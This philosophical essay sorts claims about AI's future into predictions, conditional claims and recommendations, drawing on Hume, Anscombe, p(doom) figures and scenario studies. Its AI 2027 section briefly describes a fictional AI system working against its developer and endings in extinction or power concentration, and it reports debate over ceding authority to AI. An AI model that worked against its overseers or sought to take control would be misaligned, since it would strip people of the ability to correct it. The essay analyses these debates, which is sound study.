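# Separating what will happen from what should happen in debates about the future of AI

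## Predictions, conditional claims and recommendations

Debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) cover how fast the technology will advance, how it will affect work, war and politics, whether it could wipe out humanity, and what governments and companies should do in response. People in these debates often seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. Suppose one person says that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, and another says that it will unless governments step in. The two may agree completely, because the first may expect governments to step in. Sorting claims into predictive, conditional and normative ones helps clarify such exchanges.

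A predictive claim states what will happen, all things considered, including how people will respond. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Evidence can count for or against this prediction regardless of what anyone wants to be true. The gap between AI and human forecasters already looks small. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said on a panel, as Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported, that AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans".

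A conditional claim states what happens if some condition holds. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments take decisive action, and would have arrived in 2030 if they had not. A reader can accept both dates without having an opinion on whether the governments will act.

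A normative claim states what is good or what ought to be done. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted one from the same group: "We recommend an international deal between all major world powers". If the powers never sign such a deal, that does not refute the recommendation.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume gave the classic warning about moving from facts to recommendations. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then, without remark, start drawing conclusions about what ought to be. He found it "altogether inconceivable" that the second could be deduced from the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, few passages in his work have caused more controversy. The dominant twentieth-century reading treated it as the logical thesis that no evaluative conclusion follows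 validly from purely factual premises, which R. M. Hare and others endorsed as "Hume's Law". Other interpreters take Hume to mean something narrower. Some think he denied only that strict demonstration can reveal right and wrong, which leaves open whether facts can make a moral conclusion probable. Others think he was describing how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice by feeling approval and disapproval. On this reading, someone who already has those ideas could reason from facts to moral conclusions.

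Even if the logical thesis fails, Hume's simpler argument about motives shows that recommendations need a value. Knowing that A causes B doesn't matter to someone who is indifferent to both. Hume even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. People in debates about AI differ in less extreme ways, such as over how much a delay is worth or how much risk to people alive today a larger benefit could justify, and no forecast can settle these differences.

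A recommendation rests on a conditional forecast (what happens if we do this, and what happens if we don't) and a judgement about which outcome is better. In the case of the international deal, two people might both accept the forecast that a verified slowdown would delay superintelligence by ten years. One who wants those years for safety research will favour signing, while one who thinks mostly of the diseases superintelligence might have cured in the meantime may oppose it. People with the same values can also disagree about the deal because their forecasts differ. Someone who cares above all about preventing extinction has reason to favour it only if it would make extinction less likely, and another person with the same priority might oppose it because they believe it would drive dangerous research into secret laboratories.

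Even this pairing assumes that people ought to take the means to their ends. Almost everyone who argues about AI policy makes the same assumption, though interpreters of Hume disagree about whether he thought reason requires it.

### What "will" and "should" can mean

English makes it easy to lose track of which kind of claim someone has made, largely because of two common words.

"Will" can introduce a prediction or an intention. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Anscombe (1957) used "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as "estimates of the future", and then asked how these differ. Grammar cannot distinguish them, because the same sentence can express an estimate or an intention. Her answer was that they differ in their justification, if the speaker has any to give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, discusses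 a student who announces, "I am going to fail this exam." If the student explains this by pointing to having failed every other exam in the class, that is evidence, and the announcement was a prediction. If the student says that failing will annoy the parents, that is a reason to want to fail, and the announcement expressed an intention.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the general form of Anscombe's test is that a first-person statement about the future expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it. Anscombe meant the "Why?" that asks for a person's reasons for acting, not the "Why?" that asks for evidence (why do you think there are fries in the cafeteria?) or for a cause (why did the lights go out?).

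Suppose the head of an AI company says, "We will have superintelligence by 2030." If the reason given is the growth of computing power, the statement is a prediction, and a listener who doubts it should offer contrary evidence. If the reason is that superintelligence would end poverty, the statement is a plan, and the listener can argue that the company ought to drop it. Some reasons fall in between. "We have hit every target we ever set ourselves" is evidence only if the company has set itself this target; Speaks makes the same point about a student who says, "Because I always do what I want." If a prediction turns out to be false, the speaker was mistaken. But if a company says that it will not release a model until the model is safe, and then releases it before then, the company either lied or did not carry out its intention, and people may reasonably blame it in either case.

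Anscombe also allowed that people can sincerely intend not to do something and yet believe that they will do it. An executive of a company in a race could say "we are not going to cut corners" and mean it, while privately expecting the company to cut them under enough pressure.

"Should" also has two uses. Cariani (2013), in *Epistemic and Deontic Should*, contrasts "There should be beer in the fridge" with "You should bet on Barcelona". The first relates a proposition to a body of evidence: given what we know, there is probably beer in the fridge. The second relates an action to a goal, presumably winning money, and whether we accept it depends on how likely the goal is if you take the action. Cariani calls this analysis of the second sentence incomplete but a decent first attempt.

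The difference affects what people can infer. Given that Larry certainly shopped today, the claim "If Larry shopped today, there should be beer in the fridge" gives fairly strong support for concluding that there is probably beer. The claim "If Larry shopped today, Mary shouldn't shop" plainly doesn't support concluding that Mary probably didn't shop, because people do things they shouldn't. Cariani adds the case of Sam, a superstitious Barcelona fan who always bets on the team unless a rare pattern of clouds appears. Before a match that Barcelona is slightly more likely to lose, Sam will almost certainly bet on Barcelona, but shouldn't. Similarly, companies will very probably race to build superintelligence, but that doesn't make it any truer that they should.

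On Cariani's own theory, "should" has the same meaning in predictions and recommendations. It picks out the top-ranked alternative, and the context determines whether the alternatives are ranked by likelihood or by how well they serve some goal. If he is right, a listener can't tell from the word alone which ranking the speaker has in mind. An enthusiast who wants it to happen and a worried analyst who expects it to happen could both say "AI systems should be doing most scientific research by 2030". The theory also allows new information to change the ranking of actions while the goals stay the same, so two people with identical values but different information can make opposite recommendations.

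### One number, several beliefs

Tetlock told the panel that experts like to hedge with vague phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking for explicit probabilities and scoring them against what happens. Tetlock used these tournaments to identify what he calls superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of his account, they owe that record to habits of mind rather than inside information. They think in probabilities, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and commit to a number.

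But a precise number can still leave it unclear what a forecaster believes. Let C stand for a catastrophe that AI causes, and A for rapid progress in AI. Write P(C) for the probability of C, and P(C|A) for the probability of C if A happens. The law of total probability then says:

P(C) = P(A)P(C|A) + P(not A)P(C|not A)

The left-hand side is an unconditional forecast, the probability of an event averaged over every condition the forecaster thinks possible. The right-hand side shows what goes into the average. The three invented forecasters below all think that slow progress carries a 1% chance of catastrophe.

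| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe if rapid | Chance of catastrophe if slow | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 1% | 16.2% |
| Y | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Z | 40% | 39% | 1% | 16.2% |

For X the sum is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162. For Y it is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, and for Z it is 0.4 × 0.39 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.162.

X and Y agree exactly on how dangerous rapid AI progress would be. Their totals differ by 13.3 percentage points only because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Their estimates of that likelihood are 70 points apart, and both think rapid progress adds 19 points of risk (0.70 × 0.19 = 0.133). X and Z have the same total and both put the risk from slow progress at 1%, but Z considers rapid progress half as likely as X does and nearly twice as dangerous. A reader who saw only the last column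 would miss these differences and take X for an alarmist, Y for a sceptic and Z for an ally of X.

News about the pace of progress would quickly distinguish these disagreements. If rapid progress became certain, X and Y would agree on 20%, while Z would say 39%. If slow progress became certain, all three would say 1%.

A false disagreement is an apparent conflict between two positions that one person could hold without contradiction. The unconditional forecasts of X and Y are a real disagreement, because nobody can give the same event both a 16.2% and a 2.9% chance, though X and Y agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be. But suppose X tells a newspaper that rapid AI progress would bring a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, and Y tells it that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Printed side by side, these statements look like opposing views, but Y believes both. A prediction and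 a recommendation can also seem to conflict when they don't. For example, someone may think that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and also that it should not arrive before 2040.

### An earlier sorting, from futures studies

Economists who write about AI also complain that the debates merge three separate questions. Futures studies, which began with American military planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, met the same difficulty long before these debates. Its practitioners disagreed even about what a "scenario" was. Several of them, Amara among the earliest, divided their work into the study of probable, possible and preferable futures. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) revised that division according to what the user of a scenario wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. It splits each category in two, and *The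 Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) lists the question for each of the six resulting types.

| Category | Type | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified events occur? |
| Explorative | External | What can happen to factors outside our control? |
| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? |
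| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the current situation? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the prevailing structure blocks the necessary changes? |

Recent writing on AI includes an example of each category. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the predictive example, *AI 2027*, in 2025. Rodriguez and Cox recount that it ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is explorative and describes several possible worlds, including one with strong growth, widespread job losses and a race in which safety loses priority. *AI 2040* is normative, and the AI Futures Project introduced it as "what we think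 should happen, not what will happen". It is of the transforming type because it requires a break with the present race.

These categories do not exactly match predictive, conditional and normative claims. What-if and strategic scenarios belong to different categories, but both are conditional. A normative scenario starts from a chosen target and describes how to reach it, so most of its content is also conditional, and the value judgement lies in the choice of target. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described *AI 2040* in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as both the best course of action the team could come up with and what would happen if the world took it.

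Even the "forecast" in the table differs from an unconditional forecast, because it follows only the most likely development, while an unconditional forecast averages over all of them. The invented forecaster Z gives slow progress a 60% chance. A forecast in the typology's sense would therefore assume slow progress and put Z's chance of catastrophe at 1%, although Z's overall estimate is 16.2%.

The labels also don't stop readers from mistaking one kind of scenario for another. *The Limits to Growth*, published by the Club of Rome in 1972, used a computer model of population, production and resources, and the field lost credibility when the model's predictions seemed to fail. Goeminne and Mutombo attribute much of that distrust to a misreading. The model projected where the world was heading if no profound change occurred, but critics judged this conditional claim as if it were a prediction.

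Most actual scenarios, they add, are hybrids that combine predictive, explorative and normative thinking to different degrees. The British scenarios for 2030 come with a flat prediction that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that their thesis is "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they stress how much people and institutions can still do to bring about very different futures.

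## How the three get mixed up in public statements about AI

People who argue about AI in public mix up predictive, conditional and normative claims in at least four ways. They leave out the condition of a conditional claim, mistake a forecast for an endorsement, use a forecast as if it were a recommendation, or put all three kinds of claim under one label. Writing the claims out separately shows what the two sides disagree about, which is often less than their public argument suggests.

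### Missing conditions

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title, in which "it" means superintelligence, is a conditional claim. The book's full thesis adds more conditions: that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and understand AI about as poorly as people do now. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* therefore treats the title as only a partial summary. The thesis doesn't imply that anyone will build superintelligence, so a reader who expects governments to ban it could accept the whole thesis and still expect humanity to survive.

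Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* kept the condition in the book's title. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the central claim is that we will all die horribly "if tech companies succeed at their current plans". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. But Johnson's *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026) states that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI "will lead to humanity's extinction". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to the book, begins with "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world."

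Johnson may have meant the same thing as the title, because "superintelligent AI will" can be short for "superintelligent AI would, if anyone built it". But someone who read only Johnson's sentence could reasonably conclude that the book predicts extinction. Barnett and his colleagues left out more, since Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis implies that the group's work would contribute to a catastrophe only if it helped someone build superintelligence with roughly today's methods. These two sentences show how the condition gets lost, but they are too few to show how often that happens.

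Yudkowsky has also made the unconditional prediction, which makes the misreading easier. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) cites a post from April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem" (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend). The book also contains a recommendation. Publishers Weekly called it an "urgent clarion call to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence", according to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

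There are three claims here: that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die; that someone will build it that way; and that nobody should. Almost anyone who is confident of the first claim will accept the third, since very few people want everyone to die. The main dispute is therefore about the first claim, and it is largely a technical dispute about whether engineers could keep control of such a system. Evidence about whether governments will agree to a ban doesn't help settle that dispute, although it matters a great deal to the second claim.

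### What a p(doom) leaves out

"P(doom)" is shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. To interpret such a number, we need to know what counts as doom, by when, and what the speaker assumes about how people will respond. Speakers and reporters often leave out at least one of these.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo told a journalist in 2024 that there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity (*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, The Star, 2025). Rodriguez and Cox report that he more recently gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the world adopts Plan A, the internationally verified slowdown that his group recommends in *AI 2040*.

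| Forecast | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None stated | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, about 15% | Total catastrophe | None stated | The world adopts Plan A |

Going by the numbers alone, Kokotajlo seems to have become much more optimistic. But he could hold both views at once. Suppose that both figures refer to the same outcome, and that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, which is within the 5–20% range that its authors give. Writing x for the chance of catastrophe without Plan A, we get:

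0.70 = 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × x

This gives x ≈ 76%. Over the whole 5–20% range, x runs from about 73% to 84%. So the two figures would fit someone who thinks Plan A would remove most of the danger but probably won't happen. However, the outcomes are worded differently, and he gave the figures about two years apart, so he may also have changed his mind.

A missing deadline is a problem even for people who only want to compare risks. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts estimates of the chance of catastrophe into risks per year, but can't convert the 10% figure from a survey of AI researchers because the survey set no date.

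Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises a different objection, that a single probability hides how much the forecaster knows. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of how likely a star is, because one of the three sides you've seen has one. The certainty of a star is only 1/6, because you know of just one among the six sides. Its plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack a star.

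Lohn calls the answer to the certainty question "Belief" and the answer to the plausibility question "Plausibility". An expert can express both by dividing a total of 1 into certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. The table uses Lohn's examples to show how much information a probability can leave out.

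| C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

An expert who says "25%" might have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. Two experts who say "25%" and "0.1%" might have the same Belief, as in the bottom two rows, and differ only in how strong they consider the evidence *against* catastrophe. Lohn chose these numbers because a study found this 250-fold gap between a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. Nobody asked those groups for their Belief or Plausibility, but Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

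The distinction also affects how to combine opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are otherwise ignorant, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, a standard method called Dempster's rule considers only the cases where they agree, and gives 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68) ≈ 0.04.

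Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the predicted event. Those are good questions, but the answers wouldn't supply an outcome, date or condition missing from the forecast. Lohn explicitly sets aside the ambiguity about how much destruction counts. The brief describes the worried group's 25% as the likelihood of existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction by 2100 in another. These are different outcomes, since an existential catastrophe can also be a collapse that leaves survivors.

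A p(doom) would be more useful if it specified an outcome, a date and a condition, as in "If the US and China agree to a verified slowdown, there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100." Two people who gave different probabilities for that statement would at least know that they disagreed about how dangerous AI is under a slowdown, not about whether the slowdown will happen.

### Forecasts mistaken for endorsements

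*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best AI system is working against it while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to carry on. It does so in the "race" ending, but votes 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, where humans keep control.

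AI 2027 describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives accuracy as its goal. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same branching point, so the slowdown ending is mainly a conditional claim. They endorsed choosing to slow down over choosing to race, but they did not endorse many of the other choices in either ending. In the slowdown ending, the president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and a small committee ends up controlling superintelligence. Anyone who takes that ending for a manifesto will think the team wants all of this.

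*LessDoom*, a response that broadly accepts the scenario's timelines, acknowledges the disclaimers but still objects to the two endings. The objection is understandable, because the website invites readers to "Choose Your Ending" and colors the race ending red, and a hopeful story looks like a proposal when the only alternative is disaster.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) instead judges both endings as forecasts, calling the race "the only realistic path presented" and criticizing the slowdown for relying on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede in a closing note to *AI 2027* that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and add that they don't think anyone should aim for that ending. The remaining dispute is over a conditional claim, that slowing down for a few months would be enough if a company were in this position. The *AI 2027* team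 later recommended a much longer slowdown. Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

### The November 2026 dispute over handing over control

A similar confusion affected a much more public argument in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on views within Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will safely cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that "in many cases" it should. That combines a prediction with a recommendation, and "in many cases" limits only the recommendation.

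Mills also linked this outlook to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and listed some of his past remarks, which include more than one kind of claim.

| Amodei's remark | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI systems will lead research projects and give humans orders | Predictive |
| A future economy might let AI systems distribute resources | Neither a forecast nor a recommendation, only a possibility |
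| Democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | Normative, with a condition |
| Where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI | Normative, for some decisions |
| In many cases we want to stay in charge, even if humans decide worse | Normative, in the other direction |

The Axios headline described a clash over "surrendering human free will". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should do this, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He accused the report of blurring the distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting.

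Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the two statements can both be true. Mills reported what some employees think will happen and should happen, while Amodei denied that he himself thinks people should surrender their free will. He didn't say in his denial what he expects to happen, nor did he withdraw his remark about life-critical decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. According to Castro, he did point to other essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

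Amodei's rivals objected on normative grounds. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither statement conflicts with a forecast that a handover will happen, and Amodei could agree with both.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, separated the forecast from approval of it. In a Harvard lecture published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he attacked the industry's belief that AI will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this belief because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they "agree it is good" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) gives another good example, from an employee of a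 large AI lab. He said that we can no longer stop superintelligence (a prediction), that once it exists he sees no option but AI rule (a conditional claim), and that this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying (a value judgement).

Once we separate the claims, we still have to ask whether people will hand over authority and which decisions they should hand over. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is of limited help with the second question. If a ministry lets AI draft its rules, assess its applicants and allocate its budget, each of these is a task, but together they come close to governing. Calling for "human control" doesn't settle how much to hand over. Amodei complains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) that his rivals repeat such slogans without "doing anything different in their products".

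### "It is inevitable, so we should lead"

Some people argue that someone will build superintelligence whatever we do, so we should build it first. Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation follows only with the added premise that the world will be better off if "we" lead than if someone else does. A company might reject that premise and spend its money on defences instead. It might also refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, just as a person can refuse to join a robbery that will happen anyway.

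"Inevitable" is ambiguous. It can mean that people couldn't prevent the outcome even if they all acted together, that no single company or country could prevent it alone, or that people probably won't prevent it. Advising everyone to stop is pointless only if the outcome is inevitable in the first sense.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, often because they assumed it was impossible. Whether people can slow AI is a separate question from whether they should, and her essay gives reasons to doubt that slowing AI is impossible. Societies have held back technologies with obvious uses or economic value, including human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of genetic modification. She also questioned whether AI is an ordinary arms race. If the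 winner's AI is likely to kill the winner, racing may be a bad choice even for someone who cares only about their own side.

The best reply is that competition leaves each participant unable to stop, even if they would all prefer to. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Altman told OpenAI staff that the company could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate. But he also said he favoured an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and opposed letting one company get so far ahead that it could stop all the others.

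A made-up example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careful company leads, 30% if a careless rival leads, and 5% if everyone slows down together. If the careful company slows down alone, the risk rises from 20% to 30%, so it should keep racing if those are the only options. Now suppose it can campaign for a joint slowdown, at the cost of its lead, with a probability q of success. The campaign reduces the risk if

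5q + 30(1 − q) < 20

which means q must be above 40%. And if the company could campaign *without* losing its lead, as Altman seems to hope, any chance of success would make the campaign worthwhile. (One might worry that staying in the race makes an agreement less likely, in which case the company can't treat the two as independent.)

Given those risks, the competition argument is a good reason not to slow down alone, but it isn't a reason to oppose slowing down together. Many people in the industry have concluded from it that labs should slow down together. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that more and more people who run AI labs or do research in them think no lab can safely slow the race by itself, and want governments, competitors and outside bodies to restrain the whole field. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees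 of leading labs signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development.

On whether a joint slowdown is possible, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the hardware for verification might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Yet Plan A gives its own proposal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. It evidently treats a slowdown as something governments could do but probably won't. Someone who hears only that they probably won't might call the race inevitable, but Plan A can recommend a slowdown without contradicting itself.

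Ball also rejects inevitability, partly because of his values and partly because of evidence. His statement "I despise the silent consensus" expresses a value and isn't evidence about what will happen. For evidence, he points to jobs. He thinks people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more unemployment by now if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago. He concedes that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

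The slogan combines three claims: someone will build superintelligence even if we don't; if so, the outcome will be better if we build it first; therefore, we should. The serious disputes are over whether a joint slowdown is achievable and whether the company in question would be a safer leader than its rivals. Companies have an obvious interest in saying that they would be safer.

### "Normal technology" as three claims

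In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor combine the three kinds of claim on purpose. They explain that they use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. Roughly, they claim that today's AI is a tool, that its effects on the economy and society will unfold over decades, and that people should keep control of it by ordinary means rather than drastic policies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

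One objection is that evidence for one of these claims can seem to support the others. It may be obvious that a chatbot is a tool today, but that is weak evidence about systems ten years from now. It's also unclear what would count against the thesis as a whole. Suppose AI does come to outperform trained humans at forecasting elections, contrary to the prediction. That might mean AI is no longer normal, or the prescription might still hold.

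People can also accept one part without another. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for human control and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's aim of keeping humans in charge, but they are preparing for a technology that proponents of the "normal" view do not expect any time soon. Someone else might expect AI to spread slowly and still want strict regulation, for instance to protect jobs.

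Narayanan and Kapoor have two reasons for the combination. They set out to state a worldview rather than defend a single proposition, and they reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's nature determines its effects on society. If institutions help decide how quickly AI spreads and how much authority it gets, a forecast of AI's future includes a forecast of how people will treat it. Persuading people to treat it as a tool could then help make their prediction come true.

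This is a fair point, but it suggests a conditional claim, that AI will remain a tool if institutions treat it as one. Critics who expect superintelligence would mostly dispute that, even if they agree that institutions matter, because they doubt that ordinary institutions could control a system much more capable than the people who run them.

The prescription also has some support that doesn't depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk are so unreliable that governments should prefer policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Someone with a high p(doom) could accept many such policies, but they would also want to test them against high estimates, because a policy that helps when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when the risk is high.

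## How wishes shape forecasts and forecasts shape events

Even when people word their claims carefully, what they want can change what they expect to happen. A published forecast can also change what people do, and therefore what happens.

### Wishful thinking

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) points out that the same facts about a candidate could lead someone both to like him and to expect him to win. Some voters might also have come to prefer whoever they thought was ahead.

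Desirability bias means that wanting an outcome *causes* someone to consider it more likely. To test for it, experimenters have to vary how much people want the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that did this with outcomes the participants couldn't control.

Most of these experiments used games of chance. In the earliest, from 1951, children drew from packs of cards after learning what proportion were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won them a point with one pack and lost them a point with another. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. A repeat with university students found a much smaller gap across all the proportions, with 61% expecting a picture card when it would win a point and 48% when it would lose one.

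| What participants gave | Events | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Probability or level of confidence | Games of chance | Almost none (0.01 standard deviations) |
| Probability | More realistic events, such as contests | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer "50%", whatever they hope for. If they have to say yes or no, the proportion doesn't favour either answer, so they may choose the one they hope is true. This is one reason to ask for probabilities. AI forecasters have no such known proportion to use, so the last row is probably more relevant to them, but it rests on only five experiments with very mixed results. In two of them, people judging a darts contest favoured their own team by 3 to 10 percentage points. In another,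 people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy trivia categories but too pessimistic in hard ones.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people let their wishes influence their forecasts less when they know the outcome will show whether they were right. Forecasts about 2100 lack that restraint. Strong proponents of AI risk have been more extreme on long-range questions than on short-range ones, which fits this idea but has other possible explanations. Knowing more might not reduce the influence of wishes. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, 2011), a study of weekly predictions by American football fans, suggests that information can make predictions more discriminating while also helping people justify the ones they prefer.

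Wanting something can also be a good reason to expect it. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, which makes winning more likely. Similarly, the head of an AI company who wants superintelligence by 2030 will spend money on building it, and can reasonably take that spending into account when forecasting. The same wish gives a spectator no reason to expect superintelligence sooner, because a spectator can't act on it.

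### Unwelcome remedies

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this on several political issues. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of the Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, such as through green technology, 55% did. The Democrats' beliefs did not differ between the two policies.

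Campbell and Kay found the same tendency on the left. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the figures of 22% and 55% come from even smaller groups of Republicans. The results may also fail to replicate. Zwaan, Nosek and Errington report that replications succeeded for only about 49% of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences published from 2009 to 2018.

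Some participants may also have used the proposed remedy to judge how trustworthy the source was. Someone who thinks advocates of carbon taxes exaggerate might discount a temperature figure that comes with a proposed tax, whatever they want to be true. The recommendation would still have changed what people believed about the facts.

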